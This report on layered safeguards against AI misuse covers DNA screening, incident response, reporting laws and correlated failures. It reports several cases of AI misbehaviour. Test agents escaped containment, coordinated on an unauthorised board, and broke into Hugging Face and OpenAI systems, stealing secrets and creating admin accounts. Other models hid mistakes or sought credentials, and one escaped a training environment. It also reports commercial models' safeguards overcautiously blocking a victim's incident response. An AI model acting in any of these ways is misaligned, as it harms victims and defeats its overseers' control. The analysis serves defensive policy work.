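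Very short pieces of DNA are also hard to screen. They contain less information than a whole gene, so it is harder to tell whether they are dangerous, and a stricter filter could raise many false alarms. Monrad and colleagues say that because of advances in laboratory techniques, screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. The new US threshold of 50 nucleotides is a clear improvement on 200, but Kevin Esvelt, one of the MIT researchers, thinks it still leaves too much room for misuse.

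Better tools are available. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, a free automated system that screens orders of 30 nucleotides or more without revealing customers' sequences. Its developers tried it on 67 million nucleotides of DNA made by suppliers in the US, Europe and China, and IFP says it raises few false alarms even on pieces this short. But each supplier's software checks only that supplier's orders. Suppliers would have to share information to spot a pattern across several companies, and IFP says work on an industry-wide clearinghouse has only just begun.

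## How fast can incident response limit the damage?

DNA screening gives a supplier one chance to stop a misuser, at the moment they order material. If it fails, or if the harm needs no material, only incident response remains. It usually has six stages:

1. *Notice*: a monitor, an employee, a user or a victim sees that something is wrong.
2. *Confirm*: investigators work out whether the problem is real and how far it has gone.
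3. *Contain*: they close accounts, stop software or disconnect machines so that the damage stops growing.
4. *Warn*: they tell victims, authorities and other companies at risk.
5. *Repair*: they fix the weakness and restore the damaged systems.
6. *Learn*: they find out why it happened and change how they work.

The stages overlap, and different organisations often handle them. An AI developer may notice an attack while the victim, who has to do most of the repair, knows nothing about it. If the developer tells nobody, as happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the people best placed to act may never respond.

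### Harms that take hours and harms that take months

Speed matters most when damage builds up during the attack. Suppose thieves copy a company's data at a steady rate over *H* hours, and responders cut them off after *R* hours. The share of the data that the response saves is:

1 − R/H

If the theft takes 10 hours, stopping it after one hour saves 90% of the data, stopping it after five hours saves half, and responding after a day saves none.

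A biological project does no damage until the end. In the uplift model's worked example, a misuser with a safeguarded AI model needs 20 weeks. Arresting that person in week 19 prevents the same attack as arresting them in week 3. A careful ten-day investigation therefore adds very little risk, provided somebody notices the project. Speed becomes important once people fall ill. If infections double every five days, a response that starts 10 days late faces four times as many cases.

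An AI company usually has time to investigate a virologist it suspects of misuse before acting, but it may have to suspend a suspected hacker's account before investigating.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes misuse that had already done some damage when the company stopped it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its account in November.

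A handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one of Anthropic's examples, finding a weakness in a target and getting inside took one to four hours. In another, copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value took two to six hours. These times leave out some intermediate steps, but the group could plausibly have stolen a target's data within a day or two, well before the ten-day investigation ended.

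Closing accounts along the way must have helped, but it is hard to say how much. Anthropic doesn't give the date of each ban or intrusion, so the bans may have protected the targets that escaped, or the attacks on them may have failed anyway. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, which hampered the attackers because they had to check its results.

Bans could not remove the group from networks it had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed lasting access to other teams, who might not have needed Claude. Only the victims could shut the intruders out, so the warning probably helped those organisations more than the bans did.

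### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented response followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. No person had misused a model, but the responders faced much the same problem as if a criminal had been running the agents.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, and the times are in UTC.

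| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. They decide not to stop the test |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI discovers that someone has taken over an internal software server, and takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet |
| July 11 | Agents obtain credentials for Hugging Face's systems and begin running commands there |
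| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 concerns OpenAI's own systems. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and tells the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its agents' involvement |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model responsible |

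Hugging Face contained the attack fairly quickly. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents first obtained its production credentials at 04:38 on July 11 and took their last recorded action about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. By then the agents had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on the site.

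July 11 was a Saturday. Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face did all this without knowing who had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI identified its own models five days after Hugging Face's announcement. A victim can shut out an attacker without knowing who it is, but stopping the attacker at the source is harder without that knowledge. Six days after losing access to Hugging Face, agents in OpenAI's tests were breaking deeper into OpenAI's own systems.

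### The decision on June 27

OpenAI had its first good chance to prevent the break-in two weeks earlier. On June 27, responders noticed the activity and traced it to the right test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It adds that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the agents communicating with each other.

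Stopping that test might not have been enough, because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests within two days of finding the compromised server in July. But pausing would have been cheap. Suppose that a pause costs $50,000 in delayed research and an uncontained breakout costs $10 million (invented figures). Pausing would then be worthwhile if the chance of a breakout were above 0.5%. A needless pause would have mostly harmed OpenAI, whereas a wrongful suspension harms the customer. A company should therefore want stronger evidence before suspending a customer, or keep the suspension short.

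Delay also increased the damage on July 19. More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI storage system, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account about eight hours after the agents created it.

Large groups of agents also spread a discovery quickly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents were using a method for extracting data from Hugging Face within hours of one agent devising it. Responders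 who planned for one intruder at a time would quickly fall behind.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response, and they did not check OpenAI's own report. Most of the evidence about how OpenAI responded therefore comes from OpenAI, though its account of June 27 is unflattering enough to be credible.

### How much does a 35-second stop help?

In August, OpenAI tightened its controls on research models and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 20, another research model got out of a restricted training environment. It ran for 2.5 hours, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that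 the kill switch failed and that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to stop the models if the system itself goes down. Stopping them by default will sometimes interrupt harmless research, but an emergency stop should fail this way. OpenAI now also runs frontier training without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

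Thirty-five seconds is about 1/250 of the time that the September model ran, but the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. If staff took five hours to decide, cutting the final step from half an hour to 35 seconds would reduce the total by less than a tenth. On June 27, a faster stop would have made no difference, because the staff decided not to use one.

OpenAI's changes to its decision-making address that mistake more directly. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to set severity levels at which staff must escalate a problem, and to write clearer rules about who can pause or end an activity. These changes should help if the levels are low enough to catch events like those of June 27, and if staff can act at night and at weekends.

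Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research jobs, and it can't revoke a password that an agent has already stolen.

### Safeguards that obstructed the victim

Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions to find out what the agents had touched. It first tried leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

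This false alarm was harmful because the filters blocked a victim during an emergency. Open-weight models weaken several downstream layers, but in this case they made the response faster and let Hugging Face keep the stolen credentials in the logs within its systems.

AI companies could approve incident responders in advance, much as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does for people who defend networks. That would help large security firms, but a small company may not think of applying until an attack is under way. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This seems sensible, although not every potential victim can afford the hardware.

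### How quickly can developers repair a filter?

Repair after misuse often means teaching a filter to recognise a jailbreak it missed. To test this, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave several defences a few examples of each kind of jailbreak in *Rapid Response* and had a language model write many similar ones. The best defence retrained the filter on these examples. After seeing one real example of each kind, it cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar variants by a factor of more than 15.

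If a jailbreak had worked half the time, the repair would reduce its success rate to about 0.2%, or about 3% for the less similar variants. This is strong evidence that a developer can fix a weakness without first seeing hundreds of incidents. Retraining a filter might take up only a small part of the one-month correction period in the example safety case.

But the experiment began with an example of a jailbreak. If a misuser keeps a jailbreak private, the developer can't learn from it until a monitor or a victim reveals it. The developer also has to check that the repaired filter doesn't block too many legitimate requests and that the repair works in the final version. AISI could not confirm the second for GPT-5.5.

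Neither a ban nor a repair can undo answers already given, but a repair also works against other people who would have used the same jailbreak.

### Do prepared teams lose less?

Outside AI, companies have decades of experience responding to intrusions. IBM's 2023 *Cost of a Data Breach* survey covered 553 organisations that had suffered breaches, which cost about $4.5 million on average. Organisations that did the most planning and testing of their response lost about $1.5 million less per breach than those that did the least.

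Some of that difference probably has other causes, because a company that rehearses its response is also likely to have better backups, more security staff and fewer old machines. No one has tested the effect of rehearsal in a randomized trial. Still, rehearsal could plausibly save money by revealing an outdated phone list or a broken stop button before a real incident. A drill might have exposed OpenAI's faulty kill switch before September 20.

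AI companies could measure their response times with unannounced drills instead of waiting for a real attack. A test team could simulate the use of a stolen customer key or the escape of an AI agent, then record how long staff took to notice it, decide what to do and stop it. Those three times would be much more informative than a single figure for how fast a system shuts down. Companies could publish them without revealing how the simulated attack worked.

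### Warning people before there is harm

A company can also discover a danger before anyone exploits it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to make public and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

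The public part of the response happened within four days:

- On December 2, the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and called for a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which relies on different mathematics.
- On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards.

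Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

This case has a clear advantage over the other two, because defenders can start repairs before there are any victims. Withholding the details gives defenders more time, but outsiders can't tell how much. They also can't judge how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses, because the companies won't give exact discovery dates. And since two companies found weaknesses separately, a third may do the same. The joint statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

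Vague warnings can also do harm. One US notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", while another issued the same day found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. But Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. A bank that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which of its systems to fix first. Governments and companies could reduce these problems by agreeing on one public message in advance and giving the operators of critical systems more detail in private.

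### What must companies report?

Companies have often been slow to disclose incidents when they could choose the timing. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in which its models had misbehaved, for example by hiding mistakes or looking for credentials they had no permission to use. The earliest had happened about 11 months before, in October 2025. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI now aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones, have no fixed target.

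Laws set firmer deadlines, at least for some incidents:

| Place | Deadline for reporting to the authorities | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | In force |

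California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and TensorFeed notes that the law's heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers of the most capable models. The EU's duty under the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

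These reporting deadlines are too long to help contain a fast intrusion. Hugging Face shut out its attackers in about 58 hours, and New York allows 72 hours for a report. If California's 15-day deadline had run from the alert on June 27, OpenAI could have reported it as late as July 12, when its agents were already inside Hugging Face. But for a biological project that takes months, a report within 15 days could arrive in time for the police to act.

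Which incidents a law covers matters as much as how quickly developers must report them. California's law covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer or escapes control. The 2025 espionage campaign, with its handful of successful intrusions, probably would not have qualified. A developer could therefore comply with the law without telling the state about most of the misuse it finds.

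A lower threshold would cover more of these cases, but also many trivial ones. If every ban for cyber misuse required a report, officials might receive thousands and read few of them closely. A better rule might require a quick report whenever an attacker has used a model to break into an outside organisation's systems, whatever the size of the loss.

There is little evidence yet on how well the laws work. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of the reports it receives. These will give the first official indication of how many reports companies file, although a low number could mean few incidents, poor detection or a narrow definition of an incident.

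Someone also has to investigate the reports. According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR's work on the Hugging Face case shows why the terms of access matter. An investigator who can't examine the response can't find out why staff let the test continue on June 27, which is perhaps the most useful thing to learn for preventing another case.

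### When nobody can take it back

Containment works only on what somebody still controls. Hugging Face revoked its stolen credentials, which made every copy useless, but it could not retrieve the code that the agents had downloaded.

Police can pursue someone who steals a closed model's weights, but the developer cannot repair or recall the stolen copies, just as it cannot repair or recall copies of an open-weight model. Dangerous instructions cannot be recalled either once people have saved them. Deleting the web page only makes them harder for others to find.

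Responders can sometimes make the information less useful. A software company can patch the flaw that an attack exploits, and a bank can replace an algorithm that someone knows how to break. A repair works only once the victims install it, and it can't protect what they have already lost. If a spy has copied encrypted messages and later learns how to break the encryption, moving to new standards won't make those messages secret again.

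Biology is the hardest case because a vaccine, the equivalent of a software patch, takes so long to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first country began giving the public a fully tested vaccine in December. That was exceptionally fast, but about 1.5 million people had died by then. Health agencies can use tests, masks and quarantine in the meantime, but only if they have bought the supplies and trained the staff before the outbreak starts.

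## Do the layers fail together?

When health agencies have to contain a deliberate outbreak, every earlier layer has failed. How often that happens depends on each layer's miss rate and on whether the layers tend to miss the same cases.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose two layers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful cases. The chance that both miss the same case is:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + covariance

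The covariance is zero if the layers fail independently. It is positive if a case that gets past one layer is more likely than average to get past the other, and negative if such a case is less likely to. If two layers each miss 10% of cases, the share of all cases that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

Three independent layers that each miss 10% would all miss only 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose that in 2% of cases a single condition, such as a convincing false identity, defeats all three. If each layer still misses 10% overall, it must miss about 8.2% of the other cases (0.08 / 0.98). The chance that all three miss is then:

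0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

Together, the layers would miss 2.05%, about 20 times as much as independent layers would. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 10%.

Defenders could try several improvements, with very different results:

| Defences | Chance that every layer misses |
|---|---|
| Three layers that share the condition | 2.05% |
| A fourth such layer, exposed to the same condition | 2.00% |
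| The original three, with half as many misses in ordinary cases | 2.01% |
| The original three, with the condition half as common | 1.05% |
| The original three, plus a layer outside the condition that misses half of all cases | 1.03% |

Adding a fourth layer as accurate as the others is nearly useless if the same condition defeats it, while adding a far less accurate layer that the condition doesn't affect halves the risk. Making the original layers more accurate in ordinary cases achieves almost nothing, because those cases account for less than 3% of joint failures.

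Engineers who assess nuclear plants allow for this with a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting every component of its kind. In the example, the beta factor is 20%, since 2 of each layer's 10 percentage points come from the shared condition. If a plant has several identical pumps that each fail with probability *m*, the chance that all of them fail is at least beta × *m*, however many pumps there are. Engineers estimate beta from equipment failures recorded at many plants. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was a shared cause of this kind, knocking out nearly all of the plant's backup power.

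### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method's supporters assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two US universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

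Six of the programs never failed, and the others gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Working in different places did not prevent shared faults. Those the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities, and about half of all the faults they found affected two or more programs. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard. For instance, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer looked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees.

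Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused them of misstating it. In the original study, Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, and they had said that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though by less than if the versions failed independently.

### Why hard cases make layers fail together

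A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how programs could fail together even if their authors never met. Their model gives each input *x* a difficulty θ(x), the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programs are picked at random, then:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In an example with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, Eckhardt and Lee found that it would take 17 programs to get the rate below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula.

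The model also applies to misuse if "difficulty" means how hard a misuser is to stop. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse an AI model, 900 of them casual and 100 skilled. Each of three layers misses 2% of the casual misusers and 82% of the skilled ones, which is 10% of the whole group. Within each group, the layers fail independently of one another.

| | Casual | Skilled | Total | Total if failures were independent |
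|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Past one layer | 18 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Past two layers | 0.4 | 67 | 68 | 10 |
| Past three layers | 0 | 55 | 55 | 1 |

A company that tested the second layer on the original group would correctly report a miss rate of 10%. But the layer misses 68% of the people who reach it, because most of them are skilled.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs written by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose that one layer misses 1% of half the cases and 19% of the rest, and another layer does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss only 0.19% of cases, compared with the 1% expected from independent layers.

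Some pairs of misuse layers may partly cover each other's failures. A qualified scientist with dangerous aims would pass most identity checks, but software that compares DNA orders with known sequences of concern would still flag the scientist's order. An impostor with a harmless-looking order would get past that software but fail the identity check.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI models as the programmers. It used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many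 programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

The researchers then tried every group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program made, but almost a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 tests each, because their programs shared mistakes.

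*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by 12 models for 224 programming problems. On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On unusual inputs, such as the largest value a program must handle, the figure was 72%. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When the same model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, which suggests that asking one model the same question in several ways is a poor substitute for asking a different model.

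It is less clear whether better models will fail together more or less often. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more correlated as models became more capable. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measured different things on different tasks, and neither included the leading models of December 2026.

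Safety training may have shared weaknesses too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. For example, a model might learn to pretend to share its developers' aims, or it might behave well in training but not in new situations.

Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. These three techniques had nearly the same weaknesses. Learning from human ratings had five of the seven, and the other two had those five plus one more. Six of the seven techniques depended on models carrying their safe behaviour over to new situations.

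Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of experiment. Their table can't be used to calculate a covariance because it records whether a weakness exists, not how often it causes a failure. The analysis also mostly concerns AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative, and it leaves out monitoring and other controls outside training. Its most useful lesson for misuse is that a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses can be more valuable than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the other techniques.

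### What carries over to misuse?

The numbers from these experiments don't transfer directly to these layers. The programs all did the same job, while a ban, a watermark and a DNA check use different information, so the layers' failures should be less correlated than the programs' were. N-version programming also needs a majority of versions to be right, but one working layer can be enough to stop a misuser. On the other hand, the experiments used random test inputs, while misusers choose theirs deliberately.

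The explanation for joint failure carries over from accidents to misuse better than the numbers do. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, concluded that basic insights from models of accidental failure, including those about independence between layers of defence, also apply to security. Layers can fail together because skilled people are hard for many of them to stop, just as certain inputs were hard for many programmers to handle.

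Correlated errors between AI models matter more directly, because the layers themselves increasingly use language models. An AI company may use one to assess suspicious accounts, and a DNA supplier may use one to check a customer's background. If both used the same model, a false biography that passed one check would probably pass the other. Ghanem points out that two organisations can have separate management, money and technical staff but still share blind spots because they license the same model. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text.

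Human reviewers are independent of the software only if the review process is designed for it. A reviewer who sees the software's verdict before reading the conversation may adopt it. Ghanem cites research in which people relied on a machine less when they had to form their own judgement before seeing its answer. AI companies could ask reviewers to do this for at least a sample of cases.

Repairs can also make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. If every AI company repaired its safeguards against the same list of known jailbreaks, each company's safeguards would improve, but the companies might increasingly share the gaps that remain.

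### Six causes that layers share

Public cases suggest at least six conditions that can weaken several layers, or several organisations within one layer.

| Shared cause | What it can defeat or weaken | What it usually leaves working |
|---|---|---|
| False or stolen identity | Account limits, bans, customer checks on DNA orders | Checks on the content of requests and orders |
| Open-weight model | Limits, account detection, usually watermarks | DNA screening, incident response outside the developer |
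| No stored records | Detection across conversations, tracing of watermarked content, investigation after an incident | Live filters, request limits, DNA screening |
| One classifier behind several steps | Blocking, account flags, human review, warnings to others | Request limits, identity checks, DNA screening |
| Shared screening database | Sequence checks at many DNA suppliers | Customer checks |
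| Weak jurisdiction | Legal duties to screen, mark or report; police action | Companies' voluntary controls |

One false identity could pass both an AI company's customer check and a DNA supplier's. In the biology reseller case, new identities undid the bans within days. A stolen key has a similar effect because the account belongs to a trustworthy customer. Checks on content help because they don't depend on who the user claims to be.

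Open-weight models are the clearest common cause of the layers failing together, because even better account limits and monitoring can't affect someone who isn't using the developer's service.

A company that doesn't store conversations can't detect misuse that spans several of them. It may also be unable to trace a watermarked message to an account or reconstruct what its model contributed to an attack. This one decision, often made for good privacy reasons, therefore affects three of the five layers.

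Several safeguards can fail together if they depend on the same classifier. Suppose a classifier blocks dangerous answers, and its flags also decide which accounts get human review, which conversations the company keeps for longer and which cases it refers to the police. All four safeguards fail if the classifier gives a dangerous conversation a low score. The same happens if someone accidentally switches the classifier off, as when Anthropic's biological filters did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. Random checks of unflagged accounts would find few dangerous users, but they could quickly reveal that the classifier isn't running.

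If a sequence is missing from a database that 50 DNA suppliers use, a buyer whose order is stopped by one supplier's staff can try 49 others with the same gap. Screening tools with different databases and algorithms can also share a weakness. In the Microsoft-led DNA study, several tools initially had trouble with the same kind of redesigned protein. But the study also shows that developers can look for one repair to a shared weakness and distribute it widely.

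A country without a DNA screening law may also not require anyone to mark AI content or report AI incidents, and its police may be slow to answer foreign requests. Someone operating there could find several layers already weak. International companies' voluntary controls still apply to their customers there.

These causes can also combine. A misuser could use a false identity at a company that keeps no records and order materials from a country with no screening law. But no published case seems to show one cause defeating all five layers, and five of the six causes in the table leave at least part of DNA screening intact even if nobody addresses them.

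### What happens when misusers choose their route?

Suppose there are ten AI services and ten DNA suppliers. In each group, nine miss 10% of dangerous requests or orders, and the tenth misses all of them. A misuser who picks one of each at random gets past each layer 19% of the time, and past both 3.6% of the time (0.19 × 0.19). Someone who knows which service and supplier are weakest gets past both every time.

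If a fifth of misusers know this and the rest choose at random, both layers fail in about 23% of cases. Each layer now misses about 35% of cases on its own, so multiplying the two rates would give only 12%. The AI services and DNA suppliers in this example share no software, staff or customers, but they fail together because the same well-informed people look for the weak point in each.

One company that tried to copy Claude switched to an older Claude model and to a competitor's model when safeguards blocked it.

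Misusers can also try again. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attempts, a single attempt gets past all three 0.1% of the time. With ten independent tries at each layer, a misuser would get past any given layer 65% of the time and past all three about 28% of the time. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences and that nobody keeps track of them. Bans, reports to the police and monitoring across accounts are valuable partly because they make these assumptions false.

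IFP wants misusers to be unsure which suppliers screen, and that uncertainty would also make the layers less likely to fail together. If misusers have to choose a supplier more or less at random, the chance of joint failure falls back towards the 3.6% in the example. An independent tester could preserve the uncertainty by publishing miss rates only for the industry as a whole and giving each company its own results in private.

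### Has anyone measured the correlation?

Nobody appears to have published data on how often these five layers fail on the same cases. Existing tests mostly cover one layer at a time. For example, NIST tests whether DNA suppliers recognise dangerous sequences, and AISI tests AI models' safeguards, but neither result shows whether a person who gets past one check would also get past the other.

Ghanem proposes a simple ratio for AI systems that write and check software. It divides a checker's miss rate on the flaws of one particular AI system by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher one means that the two systems tend to fail together. For misuse, the equivalent would be:

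(second layer's miss rate on cases the first layer missed) / (second layer's miss rate on all cases)

In the example with casual and skilled misusers, this is 68% divided by 10%, or 6.8.

Ordinary records can't supply both numbers. If an AI company blocks a misuser, the DNA supplier may never receive an order, so nobody learns whether the supplier would have caught the person. Researchers would have to run every test case through every layer, even cases that an earlier layer had stopped. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a single developer does something similar by leaving testers' accounts open and recording when it would have banned them.

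A useful study would also need:

- harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests and materials
- the cooperation of AI companies, DNA suppliers and platforms, with a trusted body to link their results
- testers who can choose between services and try again, as well as cases assigned at random
- separate results for different harms and levels of skill, since an average can hide a group that gets past everything
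- repeat tests whenever a company changes an important model, database or rule

No single test could cover all five layers, because no harm in the earlier examples involves both a watermark and a DNA order. Researchers would need at least two studies, perhaps one on biology and one on fake recordings. They would also need a different measure for incident response than for the other layers, because it rarely succeeds or fails completely. They would have to estimate how much of the damage it prevents.

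If the aim is only to find large common causes, the number of cases needed is manageable. In 500 cases, three independent layers with 10% miss rates would be expected to fail together 0.5 times, while the layers with the shared condition would fail together about 10 times, which is a large enough difference to detect.

Proving that joint failure is extremely rare is much harder. If testers see no joint failures in *n* independent cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is this low. A company that multiplies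 several miss rates and reports a one-in-a-million risk is therefore assuming that the layers fail independently, which it almost certainly hasn't tested.

### Are correlated layers still worth having?

Several correlated layers can still be much better than one. The chance that they all miss can't exceed the miss rate of the best layer. In the common-cause example, having three layers instead of one cuts the miss rate from 10% to 2.05%. That is about 20 times the rate for independent layers, but the three layers still stop about four-fifths of the cases that one layer would miss.

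The benefit of adding layers depends on which misusers cause most of the harm. In the example with 1,000 people, the second and third layers stop nearly all of the 18 casual misusers who got past the first, but only 27 of the 82 skilled ones. If skilled misusers cause most of the harm, the added layers reduce harm by a smaller share than they reduce the number of misusers who get through. If most of the harm comes from large numbers of casual misusers, as it may with image abuse, even closely correlated layers could be good enough.

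More layers also mean more false alarms. If three layers each wrongly stop 1% of legitimate users and their mistakes are independent, about 3% of those users will be stopped at least once. If the mistakes are perfectly correlated, only 1% will be, but all three layers will stop them. A biologist might fail both an AI company's identity check and a DNA supplier's because she has no university post. Correlated mistakes could shut someone like her out completely, so an appeal should go to someone who can review the evidence instead of relying on the earlier refusal.

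Having several layers can also tempt companies to neglect each one. Some supporters of N-version programming argued that the individual programs could be less reliable because voting would compensate for their errors. Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order. An AI company that relaxes its account monitoring because DNA suppliers screen their orders makes a similar assumption. It should at least find out whether that screening would catch the people its monitoring misses.

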